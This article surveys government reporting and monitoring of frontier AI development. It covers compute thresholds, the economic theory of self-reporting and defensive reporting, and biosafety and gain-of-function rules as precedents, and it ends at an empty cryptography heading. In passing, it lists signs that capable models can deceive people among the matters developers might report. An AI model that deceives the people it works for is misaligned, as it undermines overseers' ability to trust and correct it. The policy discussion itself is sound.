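# Government reporting and monitoring of AI development: precedents from other technologies and the cost to research

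## What governments ask developers to report, and how reporting can burden research

A reporting regime is a set of rules that requires or allows people or firms to tell a government body about specified activities or events. Banks, airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous germs have been subject to such regimes for decades. Since 2023, governments have begun to create them for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are two examples. Supporters argue that officials need information about a technology to govern it. Critics worry about the burden on researchers, who often have to gather the information, write it up and sometimes wait for an answer.

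### From voluntary report to licence

Governments can learn about an activity in several ways, which run roughly from light to heavy.

| Form | What it involves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | A person or firm may tell the government something, and no penalty follows silence | A patient tells the medicines regulator about a side effect |
| Notification | A person or firm must tell the government about an activity, which may go ahead without approval | A traveller declares a large sum of cash at the border |
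| Registration | A person or firm must join an official list and keep the entry current | A new café registers with the local food authority |
| Incident report | A person or firm reports an event that caused harm or could have caused it | An employer reports a serious injury at work |
| Periodic report | A firm gives an account of itself on fixed dates | A listed company files quarterly and annual accounts |
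| On-site monitoring | Inspectors work at, or regularly visit, the place where the activity happens | Government inspectors work inside a nuclear power plant |
| Licensing | The activity may not start until the government approves | A learner passes a test before driving alone |

The order is only rough. A licence that lasts ten years may burden its holder less than a register that needs a new entry every week, and real regimes mix the forms. The US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins, for example, combine registration with inspections. The largest step is from notification to licensing, because work that could continue unless an official objected must now wait for an official's approval.

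In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) would require licences only for the highest-risk AI activities, where lighter tools look inadequate. They distinguish a licence to release a model widely, which resembles drug approval, from a licence to develop one. Development licences have fewer precedents, though experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they can be tested.

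*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs, safety test results, safeguards, harms, and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Training details would go to government alone, while safety information would be shared with other developers and independent experts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they use only in-house.

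### What developers know and officials do not

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up and how the model performed on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science by a large group of experts. Independent researchers can't check a company's account by repeating the work, as outsiders can in many fields, because a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public.

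Voluntary disclosure still leaves much unreported. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which had rewritten indicators and included new companies. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the more open firms, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

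Companies in older industries have hidden what they knew about the harms of their products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers likewise forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative. These cases fit AI only in part, because AI developers often lack this knowledge themselves. They cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A reporting requirement therefore gives a government only what the company already knows, unless it also requires the company to investigate.

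*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists three ways governments can use the information: checking AI products that the state buys, designing policy, and deciding where to direct limited enforcement effort. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) emphasize policy design most. Officials may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public unprotected if they wait. Reports required under a fairly light law can give them evidence for designing the next one.

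Ordinary product law waits until a company sells something, but there are reasons to ask AI developers for reports earlier. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that companies use powerful systems internally to write code, analyse experiments and help build the next model, often with fewer safeguards than a public version has. Anderljung and colleagues note that thieves may also steal a model before its release. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from customer complaints and from academics and journalists who examine it, but they learn about an internal system only if the company, or someone inside it, discloses information.

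Developers in other industries have less privacy. US nuclear inspectors work on-site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem for AI regulators. To decide whether a law covers a system, a regulator needs to know the system's size and use, but it may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

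*The Closing Window* (2026) takes the argument furthest, claiming that if governments have no visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. This scenario is more persuasive for training and internal use than for release, since officials would usually notice a public launch.

### Why training compute became the trigger

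Most duties to report need a reporting threshold, the size, quantity or severity above which the duty applies. For AI, the usual measure has been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers have used, can perform about 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations therefore equals the work of about 53,000 such chips running at full speed for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because no cluster runs at full speed throughout. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its general threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

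The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test and no users to count. The calculation is simple, and a company that rents out chips can help check it without seeing how the model works. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, so the figure is at least loosely related to risk. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms and almost all university groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that imperfect proxies of this sort are easier to administer, and that companies can more easily predict whether a rule will cover them.

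Compute is still a crude proxy for risk. Some very large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter to determine which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then help determine what safeguards those models need.

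A newer difficulty is that developers can improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a developer who uses more compute when the model runs, and so needs only 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that would ordinarily take 10²⁶. Such a model would fall below both the European and the American thresholds. Ansari still considers the threshold a useful first screen and objects only to relying on it alone.

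### Four costs, three groups of researchers

Reporting can burden research through hours, delay, chilling effects and leaks. A remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others.

The simplest burden is the time that reporting takes. Administrative burden is the time and money people spend on complying with a rule, as distinct from the work the rule governs. For example, a law might require a company to submit its safety test results. If the company would have run the tests anyway, the burden is writing up the results and sending them in. If it would not have, the tests take far more time and money than the paperwork, but they are the purpose of the law and should be counted separately. Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may lack the resources to collect and document the information a reporting regime requires. A large company can hire people to do this, but in a laboratory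 of five, someone has to take time away from experiments.

A plain notification adds almost no delay before research can start, but a licence adds however long the office takes to decide. The length of the form can therefore be a poor guide to the burden. A two-page application that waits four months for a decision may set a doctoral student back a semester.

A chilling effect occurs when people drop, delay or don't publish lawful research because of a rule or the fear of breaking it. This is the hardest burden to measure, since experiments that were never run leave no record. Unclear boundaries make it more likely. Kwon and Casper point out that the same internal AI system may be doing useful work and serving as an experiment, and that a badly drawn line between the two could burden legitimate research. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a duty to disclose safety test results may lead some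 developers to test less rigorously so that they have less to disclose. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, share the concern that it could defeat its own purpose by hampering research on making AI reliable and safe.

Finally, reporting can leak secrets. A report may reveal a design that competitors would like to copy, or explain a dangerous capability in enough detail to help a criminal. Scientists can also lose credit for an unpublished idea if it leaks. Anderljung and colleagues recommend the usual precautions, which are that governments collect only what they clearly need, set rules for how long to keep it, and let few officials read it.

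Who bears these burdens depends heavily on how the rule is designed. University scientists seldom come near a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a reporting duty set at that level rarely applies to them. Lower thresholds can include them. Kolt and colleagues note that the revoked US order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. By the arithmetic above, about 53 A100 chips would reach that threshold in ten weeks, which a well-equipped university could manage. Staff hours and delays matter most to academic laboratories, because they have few administrators and their grants end on fixed dates.

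AI companies usually have lawyers and compliance staff, but only their researchers know what happened in a training run, so the researchers must supply the facts. Secrecy and the definition of a reportable change also matter more to them than to researchers outside these companies. Internal models can change continuously through further training and new tools, so a quarterly summary may soon be out of date. Reporting every change would give the government a much fuller picture but would constantly interrupt the research.

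Rules that require developers to report to the government seldom apply to outside testers, who look for flaws in AI systems without working for the developer. These testers are discouraged mainly by the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes terms of service that often prohibit safety research, which exposes testers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies will not punish people who test in good faith.

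Government reporting rules could help or hurt outside testers. A company that must report every flaw outsiders find has a new reason to keep them out, but testers may be better off than with no rules if the rules protect them and make some safety information public. The same law can also burden some groups more than others. Requiring a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not affect most university scientists, but it could delay a company's researchers for months, and outside testers would mainly get access to models later.

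### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of the argument about AI reporting rests on comparisons with older technologies, and people can easily pick the comparison that suits their view. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had largely chosen their cases by intuition. To widen the range of cases, the paper scored US federal agencies on measures such as staff expertise and fines against large companies, and the Environmental Protection Agency scored highest. A high score makes an agency worth studying, but it doesn't prove that the agency's rules worked or that they would work for AI.

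Theory can show when a company or a scientist has reason to report truthfully. Case histories show how a rule came about and how researchers responded, though a single case cannot establish how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. Legal texts show who must declare what, but not who complies. Operating records count the reports that arrived, so they omit events that nobody reported. Surveys and official estimates give the approximate hours spent on reporting, but the people who supply the figures may have an interest in making them large or small. Before-and-after comparisons come closest to measuring an effect on research, if researchers can rule out other changes in the same years as the cause. The first AI laws provide the most direct evidence about AI, but so far it covers only a short period and a few companies.

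## Theory: when a duty to report yields useful information

Economists have studied reporting mainly where the people with the information have a reason to withhold it, as polluters and banks often do. In one of their models, the heavier the fine for not reporting, the better, but in another, a heavy fine brings in so many reports that officials learn nothing from them.

### Why a firm would report its own violation

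Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start with someone who has done something harmful, such as a firm that has spilled a chemical. The authority examines some firms at random and fines any that it finds to have caused harm. A firm that owns up beforehand pays a smaller penalty and escapes examination. It wants to keep its average costs low, so it reports if

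r ≤ p × s

where r is the penalty for a firm that reports, p is the chance that the authority examines a firm that stays silent, and s is the fine for a firm it catches.

Suppose the chance of an examination is 10% and the fine is $1 million. Silence then costs the firm $100,000 on average, so it will report if the penalty for reporting is no higher than that. Halving the fine for firms that confess would not be enough, because a firm would accept a $500,000 penalty only if the chance of examination were at least 50%. Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts are often too small in this way.

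If the authority sets the reduced penalty at exactly $100,000, it does not encourage violations, because a firm that causes harm still pays the same on average. The authority also needs fewer inspections. Suppose it inspects 10% of firms, and 200 of 1,000 firms have caused harm. Without reporting, it must inspect 100 firms. Once the 200 have reported, it needs to inspect only 80 of the other 800.

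The argument assumes that firms know what they have done and how likely the authority is to find out. A firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list, or it may know that its own violation would be unusually hard to detect. If examinations miss half of all violations, staying silent costs a firm only $50,000 on average, so the penalty for reporting has to fall accordingly.

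Reports also cost money to process, which is one argument for a reporting threshold. If the authority has a 10% chance of examining a case, and each examination costs $50,000, a report saves it $5,000 on average. But it must also handle reports on the 90% of cases it would not have examined, so reporting saves money only if handling each case costs less than about $5,600. For minor harms, the authority may do better to ask for no reports.

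Most of what AI developers would report, such as a planned training run, is not an offence. The comparison still works if r includes the full burden of reporting on the developer (staff hours, delay, leaked secrets) and s is the fine for failing to report. With a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine won't persuade a purely self-interested company to file a report that would cost it $5 million in leaked secrets.

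### How heavy fines produce useless reports

Banks must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank that checks each transaction and gets an imperfect indication of whether it is criminal. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, but a short report cannot convey how strong its suspicion is. The bank pays a fine if the government later proves laundering in a transaction it did not report, but not if it reports an innocent customer.

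In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The bank therefore flags 90 criminal transactions and 90 innocent ones, and clears 810 innocent ones and 10 criminal ones. Half of the flagged transactions are criminal, compared with about 1.2% of the cleared ones. Checking costs $9 a transaction, filing a report costs $100, and the government uncovers the truth for 2% of unreported transactions.

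| Fine for an unreported crime | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Below $15,000 | Doesn't check, because paying the occasional fine is cheaper |
| $15,000 to $410,000 | Checks, and reports the 180 flagged transactions |
| Above $410,000 | Reports all 1,000 |

The upper limit is the point where not reporting a cleared transaction costs as much as reporting it, about $100 (1.2% × 2% × $410,000).

In the middle range, the government can use the reports to choose which transactions to investigate. With investigation costs that fit the model, it would investigate 82% of the reported transactions and 2% of the rest, about 164 in all, and catch 74 of the 100 criminal ones. If the bank reports everything, the government has to spread the same 164 investigations evenly across all transactions and catches about 16 criminal ones, no more than it would with no reports.

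Takáts suggests several ways to make reports informative again. The government can lower the fine, or promise banks with good records a period without fines. It can also charge a small fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less useful, an effect the bank would otherwise ignore. In the example, a $100 fee would double the upper limit to $820,000. Fines should also fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will already be investigating more, which makes a fine more likely, and raising the amount as well could lead the bank to report everything.

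Defensive reporting means filing reports of little value to avoid a penalty for not reporting. Stronger enforcement doesn't always cause it. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The model predicts this when penalties start out too low. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models firms that investors can sue for hiding bad news. It finds that tougher law can improve the flow of information, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive, as much of what AI developers know is.

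The two main models reach different conclusions about fines because they assume different kinds of reporters. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm reports its own violation. Only violators have anything to report, so a very large fine for silence does no harm. In Takáts's model, a bank reports honestly on other people's conduct but is never quite sure about it. An AI developer is in both positions. It may know that it skipped a required test, but it can only guess whether an odd result in a training run is a sign of danger. A heavy fine makes sense for hiding the skipped test, but a heavy fine for failing to report the odd result would encourage the company to report every oddity.

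### Learning and punishment need different reports

A government may want reports to learn why things go wrong, or to find and punish whoever is responsible. To learn, officials want many candid accounts, including near misses and problems that nobody yet understands, and they rarely need names. If they intend to punish, they need names, evidence that will stand up in court and a precise definition of a reportable event. If an engineer wrote, "We skipped the second test because the launch was due," a company lawyer who expected a prosecution would delete the sentence, even though an investigator looking for causes would find it the most useful one in the report.

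There is some evidence that companies behave this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, draws on experience with cyberattack insurance to describe how liability leads firms to bury findings about what went wrong, in case they become evidence of negligence. Hermalin and Weisbach's *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance* makes a related theoretical argument that managers who expect others to judge them on disclosed information start to act for appearances, and that the problem grows as the information becomes more precise.

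*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes a formal model in which incident reporting makes an AI vendor take more care. The size of the effect depends on the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the weight of enforcement that follows. For example, if a regulator doubles its penalties and companies respond by hiding more incidents, so that the share reaching it falls from 80% to 30%, the pressure on companies drops by a quarter and the regulator learns of fewer than half as many incidents as before.

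Dropping penalties altogether would leave nothing to deter a company that takes risks knowingly. One compromise is to punish concealment rather than the event. European aviation law leans this way. It combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). India's guidelines for a national AI incident database also separate reports from penalties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no other country in its sample that had deliberately made this choice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that reporting frameworks differ in the technical details they request, which reflects a lack of agreement about what the reports are for.

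### What a 400-hour report costs a small laboratory

None of these models includes the size of the reporting organisation. Much of the work of reporting is the same for every organisation, such as reading the rules, gathering records and having someone check the result. If this work takes 400 hours a year and each employee works 2,000 hours, it takes up a fifth of one employee's time.

| | Five-person laboratory | 5,000-person company |
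|---|---|---|
| Total working hours in a year | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share spent on the report | 4% | 0.004% |

The burden is a thousand times heavier for the laboratory. If one scientist does all the work, it takes a fifth of their year.

This favours a threshold that exempts small groups, and the total hours strengthen the case. If 1,000 such laboratories had to file, they would spend 400,000 hours, or 200 working years, while five large companies would together spend one working year. Officials would also have to find the five companies' reports among 1,005, so Takáts's problem would recur even if every report were honest.

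Kaplow and Shavell's argument, however, supports a threshold based on potential harm rather than size, and a five-person laboratory working on a dangerous biological model could be well above it. A short form might suit such cases. If it took 40 hours, it would use 0.4% of the laboratory's working time. A short form would also make the increase in reporting hours at the threshold less abrupt. Without one, a group that grew slightly would have to spend the full 400 hours and might choose to stay small.

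### Asking developers: the proposal by Kolt and colleagues

Kolt and colleagues propose a reporting framework for frontier developers that can be read as an attempt to change the terms in Kaplow and Shavell's comparison. They identify four reasons a company might withhold information: it could lose trade secrets, damage its reputation, expose itself to lawsuits, or reveal its problems while its competitors reveal nothing.

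Several of the framework's remedies reduce the harm a company risks by reporting. Keeping training details from competitors protects trade secrets, and developers could limit especially dangerous findings to certain agencies. Other companies would see some incident reports without the developer's name. A safe harbour would limit legal liability. Only companies that contribute safety information would receive it from others, a benefit that neither economic model includes. In a voluntary version, companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. In a compulsory version, independent auditors would raise the chance of detecting false reports, and penalties would apply to negligent or deliberate misreporting.

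The proposal deals less fully with the danger of too many reports. Its list of reportable matters includes signs that a model can plan over long periods or deceive people, which capable models may show often and in mild forms. If a law fined companies for omitting any, a cautious company would report them all. It is also unclear which information competitors may see and which only the government may see. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a method for making a model safe can also reveal how to make it more capable.

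Even a good report doesn't help if the agency receiving it cannot use it. The framework requires the agency to have strong information security, technical expertise, independence and the authority to act. According to the proposal, governments still have to build this combination.

### Watching without asking

Governments could also learn a good deal about AI without requiring developers to report anything. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, propose that governments measure AI themselves, using published research and products on the market. Officials would track which fields are attracting researchers, how quickly scores on standard tests are rising and how much computing power published experiments use. They would also test deployed systems continuously. One precedent is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2019 evaluation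 of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

Measurement of this kind places almost no burden on researchers. Whittlestone and Clark would have officials study commercial products with only an ordinary customer's access, and without privileged access to companies' internal information. They also expect the work to give governments their own technical staff, who would be better able to judge what companies tell them.

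But the approach depends on openness, and AI developers have become less open since 2021. Officials can't estimate training compute from a paper that leaves it out, and a customer can't test a model that the company uses only internally. *The Closing Window* therefore calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends that governments follow AI progress in other countries, where a domestic reporting law may have no force and outside observation may be the only option.

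The two approaches can support each other. Good outside measurement makes false reports more likely to be detected, which in Kaplow and Shavell's terms raises p. It can also make some reports unnecessary. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, drivers could declare in advance that they intended to speed, but the police would need just as many officers at the roadside to catch everyone else. By the same reasoning, a government gains little by asking researchers for facts it can read in their papers.

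### When a few rivals do the reporting

Kaplow and Shavell assume a large population that an authority can only sample, but there are so few frontier developers that a government could afford to place an inspector in each. Reports would then save few inspections and would be useful mainly for revealing what an inspector cannot easily see, which may still be a great deal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a "detection asymmetry" in the European rules, under which developers are the ones who see safety problems and also decide whether to report them.

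Takáts's problem seems less serious for reports on training runs. Five companies would file only a few each year, and an official who did not understand one could call the company and ask. The problem is more likely with incident reports, because products with hundreds of millions of users can produce a vast number of minor failures. Having few companies also weakens anonymity. Kolt and colleagues concede that the tests described in a report may allow readers to identify the developer that wrote it.

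Unlike the two economic models above, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) includes a competitor who reads the reports. In its model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets others protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. The rival may then speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

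In Ding's numerical example, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and others publish 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for warning raises the publication rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the overall risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings at all. With a confidential channel added to the original set-up instead, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, both kinds of laboratory report nearly a third of their findings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without the channel.

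Ding studies voluntary warnings, but the same formula can be applied to a legal duty. If the law made laboratories publish every dangerous finding, the rival would always speed up, and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If laboratories instead had to send every finding confidentially to a smaller group of defenders, the chance of an accident would fall by 0.4 points. These results depend on numbers chosen for illustration, and publication would also reduce risk if public warnings prevented more harm than a faster race caused.

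It is hard to tell how strongly real companies react to each other's warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme soon afterwards. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had also published some of the model's test scores, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

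The advantage of confidential reports also rests on the assumption that they never leak. A leaked report would alert the rival as a public warning does, possibly before the defenders finished their repairs.

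## Case histories: genetic engineering, cryptography and computer security research

The economic models assume that whoever has to report can tell what the rule covers. In genetic engineering, cryptography and computer security, researchers often could not tell, or found that a rule aimed at something dangerous also covered their ordinary work. Governments later relaxed or rewrote all three sets of rules, for different reasons.

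### Genetic engineering: a pause that scientists asked for

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on inserting the DNA of animal viruses. No law required the pause, but scientists appear to have kept to it.

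In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and airlocks, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

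In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, made safety rules for genetic engineering a condition of its grants. The NIH Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary workbench to a sealed building, and banned a few experiments. A scientist had to estimate the hazard, choose the matching safeguards and submit the plan to a university committee, which told NIH whether the facilities were good enough. The Guidelines did not bind private companies, though most promised to follow them.

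Some people thought the rules were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it, and then passed its own ordinance. Many biologists thought the rules were too strict, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how the rules could hold back research. In 1978 a Harvard team needed the highest level of containment to work with the human gene, and had to travel to a British military laboratory. The work there failed because a sample was contaminated. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, and the strictest requirements did not cover genes made this way. That group produced human insulin in bacteria the same summer.

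New evidence soon weakened the case for such precautions. At a 1977 workshop, specialists in infectious disease concluded that foreign DNA would not turn K-12, the most commonly used laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested a potentially dangerous case by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected.

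At the end of 1978, NIH revised the Guidelines to exempt several classes of experiment, lower the containment required for many others and let local committees make more of the decisions. It also required those committees to include people from outside the institution. In 1980 it stopped asking scientists to register most E. coli K-12 experiments with it, and by 1982 most of that work was exempt. From 2019, researchers testing gene therapies no longer had to send NIH protocols and safety reports that the Food and Drug Administration already received.

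NIH could make these changes fairly quickly because it was amending its own grant conditions. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into law, relaxing them would have taken another law.

### The 2026 draft biosafety policy

The Guidelines still depend mainly on technique. A laboratory may need committee approval to alter a fairly harmless bacterium, while a natural disease-causing one falls outside them. In September 2025 NIH (2025) began an effort to modernise its biosafety rules, and a draft replacement appeared in August 2026 in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). It would cover research with a known or potential risk to human health that involves natural pathogens, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, toxins or prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease).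 In a side-by-side comparison, NIH (2026) lists the main changes, including these:

| | Current Guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the institution | Registers its committee and updates the entry every year | Needs NIH approval of a written assurance, valid for up to four years |
| Low-risk experiments that need review | The full committee decides | One member or a small group may decide |
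| Lower containment | NIH must approve every request | NIH approves first requests for the more dangerous agents, and local committees handle the rest |
| Serious incidents | Report within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures | Notify within 24 hours and report fully within 30 days |
| Public access to reports | On request, under freedom of information law | The institution posts every report on its website |
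| Genetically modified plants | Covered | Not covered |

The draft would require less review for some research and more for other research. A scientist who adds a harmless marker gene to a cell could get one colleague's approval instead of waiting for a committee meeting. But institutions that receive any NIH money would have to review work with natural pathogens, which the Guidelines never covered, even when NIH doesn't fund that work.

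Biosafety professionals had asked for much of this. ABSA International (2026), their main association, supported the wider scope and recommended three tiers of review. It also objected to sending NIH reports of minimal-risk exposures, such as contact with a harmless microbe, which a university could handle itself. The draft mostly follows that advice, but even its lightest form of review requires approval before work starts, whereas the association had suggested that registration alone would be enough for some low-risk work. Participants quoted in NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), a record of meetings with campus safety staff, warned that the wider scope would be hardest for smaller institutions, which have fewer resources. Some also said that standard forms would help, and the draft requires them for incident reports and committee minutes.

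NIH's proposal is meant to allow learning from near misses without punishing the institutions that report them. Institutions could send confidential reports of near misses and procedural problems to a new national data centre, which would remove identifying details before analysing the reports. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions, unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. But high-containment laboratories would have to report potential releases immediately, even when a backup system worked as intended, and those reports would go on a public website. The confidential channel would therefore mostly receive reports of near misses from lower-risk laboratories, while reports of the most informative ones, from laboratories that handle the deadliest germs, would name the institution.

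The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. In mid-November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running record of regulatory changes, still listed the draft as under consideration.

### Dangerous pathogens: four policies in fourteen years

The rules on genetic engineering loosened as evidence accumulated, but rules on a small part of the same field, experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, have tightened. Biologists often call such work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers routine genetic techniques. Supporters of the pathogen experiments think they help predict outbreaks and design vaccines. Critics reply that even a very careful laboratory can have an accident, and that one involving an enhanced virus could start a pandemic.

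The US government issued policies in 2012 and 2014 that required extra review of certain experiments with listed pathogens. It stopped funding some gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014 and resumed funding in December 2017 with a new review process. In May 2024 it announced a single broader policy. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes the final version as narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

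The 2024 policy never took full effect, but Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, recorded the reactions of people who would have had to apply it. In October 2024 they brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days. Participants supported the policy's aims but could not work out which experiments it covered, what inspections would involve or what a plan to reduce risk should contain. One said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants expected two universities to interpret the same sentence differently, and nobody had offered to pay for the extra work. Because the policy covered only federally funded work, they also feared that research would move to places where it didn't apply. The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so the results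 show what kinds of difficulty arose but are weak evidence of how common each one was.

President Trump rescinded the policy in May 2025, just before its effective date, and ordered a stricter one. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines for new rules had passed and none had been issued. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, so scientists with suspended projects had no settled standard to meet for more than fourteen months.

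Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or changing which species it infects. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after outside review, as follows:

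1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist decides whether the project falls into either category and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a review group at the university, with at least five members, write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If a funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that they cannot produce a forbidden outcome.
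4. A new national review body advises the agency, within 90 days where practicable.

Scientists must also keep checking their projects after the work begins. If it may have entered the forbidden category, they must stop at once and tell the government within 24 hours. A scientist or university that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current grants and up to five years of federal funding for biology. Each year, the national review body may audit up to a quarter of all statements that a project is harmless.

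These penalties are for reporting too little, but they may not produce the defensive reporting that Takáts predicts for heavily fined banks. Declaring a project means a long assessment and perhaps months of waiting, so a biologist may find it safer to propose a different one.

The wording makes that choice more likely. Earlier policies relied partly on lists of named pathogens. The new one applies to any biological agent and calls for scientists to judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research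 that helps detect and treat disease, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

A broad rule is easier to defend here than it was for K-12. A list cannot include a pathogen that nobody has made yet, and researchers cannot safely test whether an enhanced virus is harmless by seeing if it spreads. But the pause has covered work that seems far from its target. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American debate, counts 40 projects that stopped in 2025 and would remain on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The ban mostly exempts purely computational research, including work on software that designs new organisms, but the policy applies once a scientist proposes to make the organism.

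The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept the suspended projects on hold pending the agency's own requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School listed no such requirements. The select agent rules, which separately govern possession of listed pathogens and toxins, remain in force.

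### Cryptography: from an export licence to an email

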